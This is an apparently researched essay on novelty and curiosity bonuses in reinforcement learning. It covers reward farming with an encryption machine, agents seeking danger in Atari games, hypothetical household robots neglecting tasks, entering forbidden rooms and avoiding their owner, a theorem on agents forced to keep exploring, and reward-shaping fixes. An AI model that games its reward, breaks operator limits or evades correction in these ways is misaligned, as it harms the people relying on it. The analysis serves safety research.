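He presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. The New Atlantis (2009) reported his point that what matters is the change in the number of bits, not the number itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected in the questions afterwards that an agent could maximise this reward with a machine built for the purpose:

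1. The machine picks a secret key at random.
2. It encrypts something extremely simple, such as a long run of zeros, and shows the result to the agent. Without the key, the result looks like static, so the agent has to store every bit.
3. It reveals the key. The agent can now replace the whole stream with the key and a short note that says "encrypted zeros".
4. It picks a new key and starts again.

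At 100,000 bits per second, the machine would show the agent 360 million bits in an hour. A 256-bit key would then save nearly all of them.

This is farming, not wireheading, because the agent finds a shorter description every time and the system measures the savings correctly. But after the first few rounds the agent has learned nothing useful. The reward doesn't saturate, because knowing the old keys doesn't help with the next one.

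It also lacks the cap that stopped the needs-based agents from gaining this way. The savings can't exceed the number of bits the agent has received, but that number keeps growing. The machine comes close to this limit, so hardly anything in the ordinary world could give a larger reward. Few natural patterns reduce an hour of apparent static to a couple of hundred bits.

### Does the objection hold for limited learners?

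The trick works only if the agent can't find the key by itself. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines a closely related example, which Looks credits to Steve Rayhawk. A random-number program expands a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits that looks random. The agent stores the sequence and then looks up the seed. Its gain depends on its computing power and on how it counts the computation it uses.

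| The agent's abilities | Gain from learning the seed | With n = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| It can try every seed, and computing time costs nothing | None | 0 bits |
| It can try every seed, and time has a logarithmic cost | At most about log n | About 5 bits |
| It can't try every seed | Nearly the whole sequence | About a trillion bits |

An agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from the seed because it already has a short description of the sequence, which is to try every seed until one reproduces the start. The objection therefore fails for ideal learners. But as Looks points out, compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, and those agents gain the most from the seed.

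An agent can also be too limited to use the trick, because it must be able to decrypt the data once it has the key. A small neural network that predicts the next camera image probably couldn't learn to do this, so the machine would look like static to it throughout. The agent must also find or build such a machine, which a robot that considers only its next reward is unlikely to do.

The objection therefore applies to agents that can run a decryption program and plan ahead but can't guess a long key, which would include any agent that can write and run ordinary software. The argument concerns what would maximise the reward, and it doesn't prove that such an agent would discover the trick in training. Metoyer's needs-based farmers are a reason not to assume that trained agents do whatever earns the most reward.

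Looks suggests weighting the savings by the kind of data, so that compressing books or images of faces would earn a reward but compressing random-looking sequences would not. This would remove the incentive to build the machine, provided the agent couldn't disguise its output as a book. But the designer would then have to decide in advance what is worth learning, and the original proposal was appealing because it didn't require this.

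His other caveat concerns the way people discount future rewards. An agent with a fixed discount factor never reverses its preference between two rewards just because they have come closer. People and many animals behave more as if a reward r at a delay of t were worth r/(1 + t). Suppose an agent that discounts this way must choose between 2 points after 10 steps and 3 points after 14. The rewards are worth 0.18 and 0.20, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. Ten steps later, the smaller reward is available immediately and is worth 2, while the larger is worth 0.6, so the agent takes the smaller. Such an agent could abandon a long task for a quick discovery, even though it had planned to finish.

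### Predicting what will stay interesting

An agent receives Schmidhuber's reward only after it has learned, so it needs a forecast to choose what to study next. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore defines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it keeps going.

They imagine a search through more and more complex explanations of some data. Now and then, the search finds one that shortens the total description. The stagnation length is how far the search has gone, in bits of complexity, since the last such success. They prove that the probability of another success is roughly:

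2^(−stagnation length)

Each additional bit of stagnation halves the chance, so after 10 bits it is about a thousandth of what it was. The formula leaves out error terms that can be large when the stagnation is short. It holds in worlds where short strings, or strings that short programs can produce, are more common. In worlds where strings that are quick to compute are much more common, the expected progress is close to zero from the start.

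The proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on three very simple computing systems. They ran every program up to a certain length, from about 34 million programs in one system to 2.3 billion in another, for up to 100,000 steps each. Again, the more time had passed since the last progress, the less progress remained on average.

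This suggests that an agent with several activities should stay with the one that produced a discovery most recently and leave the one that has gone longest without a discovery. The size of the last discovery matters little in this analysis, whereas the robots in the Playground Experiment chose the activity in which they had recently made the most progress.

This definition doesn't rule out the encryption machine. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say the most interesting new object is one that makes the agent's existing knowledge easier to describe. The key is such an object for an agent that has stored an hour of encrypted zeros. Under the stagnation rule, the agent would give up on the encrypted stream. But if it applied the rule to the machine as a whole, it would see a large, recent success every time a key appeared.

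### Would curiosity make an AI safe?

In his paper, Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks, and he openly ignores the possibility that curiosity could "kill the cat". He doesn't argue there that a highly curious AI would protect people in order to keep learning from them, though someone might hope so because people are among the most complicated things an AI could study.

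The hope depends on people staying interesting to the AI, but its interest can run out. By the stagnation rule, an AI that had learned nothing new about people for a long time should expect to learn little more. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that biological systems and the weather may offer an almost endless supply of patterns. People may well do the same, so the AI could take a long time to reach that point.

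Even then, people would have to remain more rewarding than anything else the AI could spend the same time and resources on. That might be hard, because the encryption machine gives close to the maximum reward for as long as it runs.

A system can earn a reward for learning about people without treating them well, because the reward doesn't account for how they feel about being studied. If the household robot has never seen how its owner reacts to a smoke alarm at three in the morning, it would learn something by setting one off.

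## When is a switch dangerous?

Agents trained on a novelty bonus sometimes seek out hazards that their task doesn't require them to face. Burda and colleagues noticed this in 2018 in agents they had trained with random network distillation. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent would often collect all the game rewards it could reliably get and then keep interacting with objects that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in Pitfall!, and Burda and colleagues called this behavior "dancing with skulls".

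Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent has seen few of them compared with safe states and their bonus stays high. A record of the bonus over one episode fits this explanation. Of the spikes that the researchers matched to events, eight came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, four when it lost a life, three when it passed a difficult obstacle and only two when it picked up an object.

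The way these agents counted future reward may have contributed too. Their extrinsic return stopped at "game over", but their intrinsic return continued into the next game. Once an agent had collected the game rewards it had learned to reach, it had little score left to lose, so dying only meant spending time replaying familiar rooms. Burda and colleagues chose this deliberately because an agent whose intrinsic return ended with the game might avoid a tricky jump towards a secret room.

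The observation was qualitative. Burda and colleagues describe what they saw the agents do, but they didn't report how often it happened or test their explanation. It also did no harm, since nothing outside the game depended on whether the agent survived. For a robot in a house, a switch can do harm under any of five conditions:

| Condition | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The abandoned task needs attention | The robot goes to the cellar while the kitchen tap is running | Experiments show agents neglecting tasks, but not the damage that follows |
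| The operator has not permitted the new activity | It goes into the study | Argument only |
| The agent can create novelty by disturbing things | It tips out drawers to see how the contents land | Experiments show a lasting incentive, but not the damage |
| Novelty lies close to danger | It practises turning at the top of the stairs | A grid-world experiment, and the skulls |
| Nobody can undo the damage | It breaks an antique vase | A grid-world experiment and a theorem |

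### Leaving work that needs attention

When the household robot leaves a stack of plates to go to the cellar, the owner loses some time. Leaving other tasks unfinished can do more harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that stopping suddenly can be far from passive if a robot is carrying a heavy box.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an uncorrected novelty bonus can change the optimal policy to one that favours novelty over finishing the task. A designer might respond by adding a large penalty for the consequences, but the agent may discount it to almost nothing. Suppose the sink will overflow in 100 steps and a flood carries a penalty of 1,000 points. When a robot with a discount factor γ of 0.9 decides whether to leave, it counts that penalty as a loss of about 0.03, far less than the bonus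 of 1 for its first look into the cellar. At γ = 0.99, the same penalty counts as 366 points, so the robot does better to turn off the tap first.

The television in the maze and the alarm example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* both showed that a bonus can draw an agent away from something more useful. The neglect caused no damage in either case, so it is only an inference that such neglect can be harmful.

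### Going where it isn't allowed

A rule that keeps the robot out of the study also keeps the study unfamiliar. With a count-based bonus of 1/√n, 400 visits to the cellar reduce the bonus there to 0.05, while the bonus for a first visit to the study would still be 1. The longer the robot obeys the rule, the more attractive the study becomes compared with everywhere else.

Entering can be harmful even if the robot touches nothing, for example because the study contains patients' medical records. It can also put the robot where a small mistake would do serious damage. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a designer might want to keep a cleaning robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there.

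None of the experiments described so far included a rule about where the agent was allowed to go, so they can't show how often a bonus would lead an agent to break one.

### Making novelty by disturbing things

A robot that has explored the whole house can still produce new observations by rearranging it. If ten objects can each be in any of five places, there are almost ten million arrangements, and the owner would call only a few of them tidy. A novelty bonus based on a separate count for each arrangement therefore rewards the robot for continuing to move things around, which conflicts with tidying up.

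Some bonuses reward disturbance more directly. *RIDE* (2020) introduces one for actions that change the agent's surroundings and compares it with a count-based bonus, random network distillation and a prediction-error bonus on a MiniGrid task with twelve rooms. Those three fell to very low values early in training, but the RIDE bonus remained higher than the others after 100 million frames, so the agent still had an incentive to change things.

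The bonus for causing changes in *RIDE* was useful in MiniGrid, where the changes included opening doors and entering new rooms, and nothing could break. *RIDE* therefore gives evidence that the incentive lasts, but not that it causes harm. In a house, the same kind of bonus could reward a robot for emptying a drawer onto the floor as well as for opening a door.

### Novelty next to danger

Skulls and laser gates combine novelty with danger because the game's designers put them where players had to get past them. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested this combination more carefully in a grid world. Stepping into lava killed the agent and ended the episode. On ice, the agent slipped and couldn't control where it ended up. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a gap between walls and lava to get out. It could reach the larger area beyond by a shortcut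 across the ice or by a longer but more reliable route.

The agents in this test had no extrinsic reward. Some earned a reward for curiosity, either by visiting rarely seen states or by gaining information. Others earned a reward for competence, which Mantiuk and colleagues measured as empowerment, the influence of the agent's actions on what happens next. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. If each action reliably leads to a different result, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the result doesn't depend on the action, empowerment is zero, so slippery ice gives little reward.

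Each agent ran for 10,000 steps, in five rounds. The agent that maximised information gain discovered the most states, but it often died. It kept going onto the ice to learn how it would slip, and sometimes it slipped into the lava. The agent that maximised empowerment never died, but it also never left its starting state. A third agent, which earned the sum of the two rewards, explored most of the world and discovered more states per death, because it avoided the ice once it learned that it had little control there.

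In theory, information gain should eventually fade even on ice, because the agent can learn how often it slips in each direction. But Caron and colleagues' proof of this concerns the long run, and an agent can die many times before the gain fades.

Mantiuk and colleagues also ran Dreamer, an agent that learns its own description of the world from images, for a million steps. The combined reward again helped, but less clearly. With only the empowerment reward, Dreamer explored its starting room but never got through the gap.

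Mantiuk and colleagues also trained Dreamer agents on intrinsic rewards alone in four kinds of grid world, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. They then moved the agents to new layouts with only the extrinsic reward. Agents trained on curiosity did best in the predictable worlds, and agents trained on empowerment did best in the random ones. A combination of information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as either alone. These scores measure task performance, so they don't show whether the habits learned in training made the agents safer.

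The main result depends on the layout, because the hardest thing to predict was close to the thing that killed the agent. The curious agent would have died less often if ordinary floor had surrounded the ice. Empowerment would also fail to protect against some hazards. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a button that cuts off power to a million houses. Being able to press it adds at most 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a button that turns off one lamp.

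### Damage that nobody can undo

The agents in the lava world could always start again. If a mistake is permanent, even a very small risk becomes serious once an agent has taken it often enough. Suppose each novel action has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible failure, independently of the others. Over 1,000 such actions, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk of each action would have to be about a hundred times smaller.

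A larger weight on the bonus, β, makes switching more dangerous because the robot explores for longer. In the earlier cellar example, the robot made about 400 visits before returning to the plates when β was 1, and about 1,600 when β was 2. If each visit carried a 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 33% in the first case and 80% in the second.

Real risks may fall as the robot learns. If the risk per action starts at 0.1% and halves every 100 actions, the total chance of failure is only about 13%, however long the robot continues. But the robot has to learn about the danger from something other than the disaster itself.

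A task switch can also expose an agent to more danger than occasional random actions do. Suppose the robot can move in four directions and the cellar stairs are ten steps away along one particular path. Ten random moves would follow that path about once in a million attempts, but a robot that explores deliberately can go straight there. Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that exploration methods that follow a consistent plan over many steps could do more harm than random actions.

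### A theorem about agents that must try everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and examine what happens to agents with a widely used guarantee of good performance.

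An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate), its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. An agent at the bottom of a pit therefore counts as optimal if no other policy could do better from there.

The theorem applies to any event. If the agent is asymptotically optimal and one assumption about its environment holds, then with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means, roughly, that from some time onward the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause the event with even a small fixed probability.

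Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event of the agent's destruction. If that event becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital, where a patient can use even a pen for self-harm.

The assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent can't reach a situation where it gets nearly the maximum reward forever. The proof goes roughly as follows.

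1. Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to carry out some plan, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, but stops trying it after a finite number of attempts.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience would be the same in both environments.
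4. In the second environment it would be missing the best possible reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An agent that has the guarantee must therefore keep trying the plan, without end.
5. If every attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

The last step is the same calculation as the 63% example, but with no limit on the number of actions. A second theorem covers agents whose performance becomes optimal only on average over time. For those agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

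Cohen and colleagues also tested three asymptotically optimal agents, two of which explore by seeking information gain, on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Averaged over 20 runs, all three did worse than an agent that let a trap-avoiding mentor do its exploring, because they explored until they fell into the traps.

### What the theorem doesn't imply

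Under the theorem, the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated, but this could take a second or a million years. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two will happen. A robot could be incapacitated without any accident if its owner permanently locked it in an empty room where it had no way to damage itself.

It also doesn't cover every curious agent. A typical neural network trained with a fading novelty bonus is not guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Such an agent may stop exploring too early to find the best reward, but stopping early may also help it survive. A designer could also build in the knowledge that putting a mop into a socket never leads to endless reward, so the agent wouldn't need to keep checking.

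Even an agent that acts optimally on its beliefs can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses at each step between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and pressing a button. The button either always gives 0, or gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent considers the two possibilities equally likely. The discount factor is 0.9, and the values below are scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every step.

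Pressing the button once at the start, and continuing only if it gives a reward, has a value of 0.5875. Never pressing it has a value of 0.5, so it makes sense to explore. But if the agent presses the button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button never gives a reward rises to about 99%. Pressing it once more then has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent does better to take the certain reward. It may miss out on a better reward forever, which is why it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

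An agent that can stop exploring isn't necessarily safe, since its first experiment could be fatal. But given the theorem, a strong performance guarantee looks less desirable in a dangerous environment, because the agent has to keep taking risks to meet it.

### Can boredom keep an agent alive?

Dying in a game usually sends the player back to the start, which a curious agent has already seen many times. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues trained agents on a prediction-error bonus with no extrinsic reward and removed the signal that normally marks the end of a game. Death was then just another event, followed by the opening of the next game. The agents still avoided it, because they could predict the opening well and earned little bonus there.

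In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and the remaining bricks form increasingly complicated patterns. When the player runs out of lives, the game restores the complete wall. An agent that avoids losing therefore sees patterns that are harder to predict, and it also scores points.

This protection depends on how much bonus the agent would lose by dying. Suppose it receives a bonus of 0.5 a step in new territory, and after dying it would need 100 steps through familiar rooms, at 0.01 a step, to get back. Ignoring the discount, it would lose about 49 points of bonus. If the new territory also becomes familiar and gives only 0.01 a step, the agent loses no bonus by dying.

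The protection also disappears if restarting earns novelty reward. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) discusses training environments that build a new random world for every episode, where agents with a lifelong novelty bonus tend to get trapped around the newly generated states. In such an environment, the agent could earn more novelty reward by dying. An episodic bonus could have the same effect even in an unchanging world, because its memory starts empty each episode and the opening room counts as new again. Both conclusions are inferences, and they apply only if the agent's return includes rewards from later episodes.

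Rewards other than novelty can also encourage an agent to die. Burda and colleagues warn that if the extrinsic return continued from one game to the next, an agent could collect a reward near the start, deliberately get a "game over" and repeat this forever. With an end-of-game signal and a penalty for every step, an agent would try to finish the game as quickly as possible, even by dying.

Even an agent that would lose a lot by dying can die by accident. In the lava world, the agent that sought information gain kept slipping to its death, even though each new episode put it back in the corner it had already explored. Boredom gives an agent a reason to avoid death, but not to stay away from danger. Jumping over a skull without touching it gives the agent a bonus and avoids the boring restart, so an agent that jumps well can keep doing it for a long time.

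An agent in a game can learn the consequences of dying by dying thousands of times, but a household robot that falls down the cellar stairs may never work again. Before it falls, the robot has no experience of the consequences, and a prediction-error bonus may make the stairs more attractive because the robot can't predict what will happen there.

A strong incentive to avoid restarting can also cause trouble. Burda and colleagues trained two curious players to play Pong against each other, and their rallies grew so long that they reached a limit of the game software. The background began to change colour at random, and the game stopped responding to the players. Nothing suggests the players were trying to cause this. In a house, an owner who carries the robot back to its charger also returns it to familiar ground. If the robot had learned to avoid boring restarts, it would have a reason to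 avoid the owner too.

Most of the harm a robot can do in a house doesn't end its episode. Breaking a vase or flooding the kitchen, for example, gives the robot something new to observe while the episode continues.

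## Can the bonus be designed so that the agent keeps to its task?

A novelty bonus helps an agent find distant rewards, but it can also make leaving the task the best choice. Designers have therefore looked for bonuses that guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. The problem is clearest when the agent can't undo its decision.

Suppose the household robot stands in a hall between the kitchen and the cellar, and whichever door it takes locks behind it for good. Each room is then an absorbing state, meaning one that the agent can never leave. The kitchen gives a task reward of 1 at every step, starting with the step on which the robot enters. The cellar gives no task reward but pays a bonus of 2 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the returns are:

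| | Task reward | Bonus | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cellar | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The bonus changes the best policy from choosing the kitchen to choosing the cellar. If the designer multiplies the bonus by a weight β, the cellar is worth 20β, so the kitchen remains the better choice if β is below 0.5. But in a real house the designer would need to know the threshold for every choice the robot might face, and a bonus small enough for all of them might be too small to help the robot explore.

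### A bonus that depends only on the state

In this example, the bonus depends only on which room the robot is in. Malomgré and Simoens (2025) claim in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* that such a bonus can't change the set of optimal policies. Their own bonus rewards an agent for being in states like those an expert visited. They train autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) on recordings of the expert. The better these networks reconstruct the agent's current state, the larger the bonus.

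Their appendix offers a proof. It splits the value of each policy into a task part and a bonus part, so that for any two policies:

difference in combined value = difference in task value + difference in bonus value

This equation is correct. The appendix then argues that the last term can't affect the ranking of policies, because the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's actions. But the agent's actions determine which states it reaches. The kitchen's task value is 10 higher than the cellar's, but its bonus value is 20 lower, so its combined value is 10 lower. The bonus therefore reverses the ranking, and the appendix's claim is false.

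An example in the same appendix points to the error. Six states lie in a row, and the agent can step left or right. The first three states and the last each give a bonus of 1, and the last also gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. Malomgré and Simoens warn that an agent driven mainly by the immediate bonus could get stuck near the start. However, a perfect planner would stay there too. If γ is 0.99, as in their experiments, and there is no time limit, stepping back and forth near the start has a discounted return of 100, while walking straight to the end has a return of about 13.

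The main text states this more carefully, adding the condition that the bonus decays to zero. The final reward is then the task reward alone, but this holds for any bonus that decays to zero, whether or not it depends only on the state.

The error doesn't invalidate the experiments. With good demonstrations, the bonus reliably improved learning in three of five simulated bodies. In a fourth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the networks recognised expert behaviour near the starting position but gave little guidance beyond it, and the agent stayed close to the start.

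### Bonuses that cancel out

Some bonuses do leave the best policy unchanged. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, build on a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell, which Malomgré and Simoens also cite. The proof concerns potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent earns a bonus for each move from s to s′:

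F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Writing Φ₀ for the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ for the next and so on, the discounted bonuses over T steps add up to:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γ^T Φ_T − Φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, as in the sum that capped the needs-based reward in Metoyer's experiments. The agent can't change Φ₀, because it is already in the starting state. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, γ^T Φ_T shrinks to zero. All policies then get the same total bonus, so their ranking depends only on the task reward.

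In the two-room example, suppose the cellar has a potential of 20 and the hall and kitchen have zero. Entering the cellar earns 0.9 × 20 − 0, or 18 points. Each later step there earns 0.9 × 20 − 20, or −2 points. These losses add up to −18 after discounting, which cancels the gain. The robot therefore gains nothing overall from the cellar and does better in the kitchen.

This cancellation can fail if the episode ends early. After ten steps in the cellar, the robot has not yet lost all 18 points, and its discounted total is still about 7.0. Ten steps in the kitchen are worth only 6.5, so the robot would choose the cellar again. Forbes and colleagues adopt a fix from earlier work, which sets the potential to zero when the episode ends. The robot then loses 20 points on its last step in the cellar instead of 2, and its total bonus is zero.

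A designer can guide the agent by giving each state a potential, for example a higher one for places closer to the goal. But a novelty bonus also depends on where the agent has been, so fixed potentials can't reproduce it.

### Repaying a novelty bonus

Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), the method that Forbes and colleagues introduced, can convert most novelty bonuses. They start from the fact that any bonus F_t equals the discounted total of all bonuses from now on, U_t, minus the discounted total from the next step on:

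F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

This already has the form of a potential-based bonus, with Φ_t = −U_t. The designer doesn't have to know the future total, because the agent receives only the ordinary bonus F_t at each step before the last. At the last step, the system subtracts all the bonuses the agent has earned during the episode, each scaled up to offset discounting.

Suppose an episode has four steps, γ is 0.9, and the robot earns bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. At the fourth step it earns no bonus and loses:

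1/0.9³ + 0.5/0.9² + 0.25/0.9 ≈ 2.27

Measured from the start of the episode, the bonuses add 1.65 and the later deduction subtracts the same amount. At any point in the episode, the deduction for past bonuses is already fixed, and any new bonus will be deducted in full. The robot's choice of action therefore can't change the net total.

The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later. Count-based bonuses, prediction error and random network distillation meet this condition. Empowerment doesn't, because it measures what the agent could achieve with future actions.

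If the agent understood all this from the start, the bonus would not affect its behaviour. The bonus helps only because the repayment comes so late that the agent takes a long time to learn about it. Until then, the agent follows the bonus into unfamiliar places, where it may find the task reward. Forbes and colleagues deliberately make the repayment hard to discover.

The delay can also mislead the agent. The agent collects bonuses throughout the episode and receives a large penalty at the end, so it may learn that the final states are bad, even though the goal is usually one of them. The normalised version of PBIM reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each one, which makes the expected bonus zero at every step.

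### Repaying sooner

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extend the method to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), in which a bonus can be taken back before the episode ends. A matching function sets what share of each bonus the system takes back at each later step. The shares must add up to the whole bonus, and the system can't take any of it back before the agent has earned it. Forbes and colleagues prove that any such scheme preserves the optimal policies, and that every potential-based bonus that preserves them can be written as such a scheme.

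The simplest schemes have a fixed delay of D steps:

bonus at step t = F_t − F_{t−D}/γ^D

With a delay of 10 and γ of 0.99, a robot that receives a bonus of 1 loses about 1.11 in reward ten steps later. If the episode ends first, it loses an amount scaled to the shorter delay at the end. A delay of zero cancels every bonus immediately, which has the same effect as giving no bonus. A delay as long as the episode gives PBIM.

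Forbes and colleagues tested these schemes on DoorKey, the MiniGrid task that Metoyer also used. The bonus was α/n for the nth visit to a square within an episode, with separate counts for when the agent was carrying the key. It stayed active throughout 10 million steps of training. The table shows the average episode length at the end of training. Shorter is better, and the limit is 640 steps. The PBIM and GRM results are for the normalised versions unless marked otherwise.

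| Reward scheme | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Training steps to converge, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | Did not converge |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.1 million |
| PBIM | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.3 million |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 | 634.7 | Did not converge |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.2 million |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.7 million |

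In the second setting, the agent reached the goal with the ordinary bonus but took about 24 more steps than with GRM. Forbes and colleagues explain how the ordinary bonus can reward procrastination. Waiting one step reduces the value of reaching the goal by at most 1 − γ, or 0.005. Turning on the spot during that step counts as a second visit to the same square and earns α/2, or 0.0125. In the first setting, waiting one step reduces that value by up to 0.01 and earns only 0.0025, so the agent has little reason to delay.

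GRM removed most of the delay, and PBIM removed less. Forbes and colleagues suggest that, because PBIM cancels the bonus late, an agent can be misled for so long that it doesn't settle on the best policy in time. They report the variation among 16 parallel processes but not among repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the figures would change if someone repeated the experiment.

The earlier paper also tested PBIM on Cliff Walking, a small grid in which the agent must walk along a cliff to a goal. Over ten runs, agents with an ordinary random network distillation bonus never learned to reach the goal, because the bonus kept them exploring. Agents with normalised PBIM earned as much task reward as agents with no bonus. The grid is easy enough to solve without a bonus, so this experiment tests whether PBIM keeps the bonus from disrupting the task, not whether it helps agents explore.

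### Correcting the bonus action by action

PBIM fails in long episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, where the longest allowed episode is 4,500 steps. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of such an episode would require a repayment of roughly 10¹⁹ at the end. Repayments of that size occurred in training, and after receiving them the agent almost immediately learned to stand still at every step and never scored.

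Their new method, ADOPS, uses no repayments. It checks whether the bonus would make an action look better than it is for the task, and changes the bonus only if so. To do this, it uses the agent's own estimates of two kinds of future reward, task reward (E) and bonus (I). For each, V is the value of following the current policy and Q is the value of taking a particular action first. The system calculates:

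gap = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + Q_I)

1. If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, its combined value should also be lower. If it isn't, the system reduces the bonus until the combined value is slightly lower.
2. If the action is at least as good for the task, its combined value shouldn't be lower. If it is, the system increases the bonus to close the gap.
3. Otherwise the system leaves the bonus alone.

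Suppose the household robot currently chooses the kitchen half the time and the cellar the other half. This policy is worth 5 in task reward and 10 in bonus, or 15 combined. The cellar is worse for the task but worth 20 combined, so ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 5. The kitchen is better for the task but worth only 10 combined, so ADOPS adds 5 to its bonus. The kitchen is now worth 15 and the cellar slightly less.

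Unlike PBIM and GRM, this method lets some actions earn more total bonus than others, as long as they remain in the right order for the task. It also works in tasks that never end, and with bonuses that depend on future actions.

The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm doesn't settle on a policy that changing one action would improve. In the experiments, the margin that kept a worse action's value below a better one's was only 0.0000001. A small error in the robot's estimates could therefore make the cellar look like the better choice again.

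Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation, using 20 runs for most methods, 10 for each version of GRM and one for each version of PBIM. Both versions of GRM scored significantly lower than the ordinary bonus. All versions of ADOPS scored higher than the ordinary bonus on average, but Forbes and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement only for a variant that phases in the corrections during training (p = 0.038). Because they made many comparisons, this is modest evidence that the corrections improve play. The evidence that ADOPS beats the earlier policy-invariant methods is much stronger.

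The phased version may have done best because the estimates are poor early in training, when corrections based on them could do more harm than good. But it also leaves the agent free to neglect the task for the bonus during that period.

### Letting the bonus fade

A simpler approach is to reduce the weight on the bonus until only the task reward remains. Malomgré and Simoens multiplied the weight by a constant slightly below 1 at each step, so the weight halved every 139,000 to 693,000 steps, depending on the setting. They chose faster decay when the expert was poor, but a designer who doesn't know how good the bonus is has less basis for choosing a rate.

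Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) reduces the bonus's weight linearly to zero. Forbes and colleagues had it reach zero halfway through training on Montezuma's Revenge. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. Removing the bonus restored the right objective, but the agents could no longer play well. Their early success probably came from the smaller weight, since halving the initial weight also made a version of ADOPS learn faster. The usual weight of 1 may be too large for this game.

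A Bayesian bonus can fade without a schedule, because it depends on what the agent still has to learn. Caron and colleagues, whose convergence proofs appeared earlier, estimate the expected information gain of an action before the agent takes it:

expected gain = uncertainty of the average forecast − average uncertainty of the individual forecasts

In the earlier example of a switch that controls one of two lamps, the robot could have two models, each certain that the switch controls a different lamp. Their average forecast has 1 bit of uncertainty but each individual forecast has none, so pressing the switch is worth 1 bit. For a coin that both models treat as fair, the average forecast is as uncertain as the individual ones, so the toss is worth nothing.

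The information gain bonus fades separately in each part of the environment. In a room that the robot had never entered, it would stay high until the robot had learned about the room, whereas a schedule based on time would reduce the bonus even there. Learning Progress Monitoring has a similar advantage, since its reward falls when the agent's predictions stop improving.

But a bonus may fade too late. Suppose the cellar behind the locking door gives a bonus of 4/√n at the nth step. The bonus falls to the kitchen's reward of 1 at the sixteenth step, after which the robot would prefer the kitchen. But with γ = 0.9, the cellar is worth about 17.9 at the start, compared with 10 for the kitchen, so the robot enters the cellar and is still locked in when the bonus has faded. The convergence proofs concern an agent's values after unlimited data, so they don't rule out a choice like this one.

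### Separate policies, limits and questions

A designer can also leave the bonus unchanged and train two policies. One explores to earn the bonus, and the other, which performs the task, learns from the resulting experience using only the task reward. Pîslar and colleagues' two-mode Atari agents worked similarly when their explore mode used a novelty bonus. In the two-room example, a well-trained task policy would choose the kitchen however large the bonus was.

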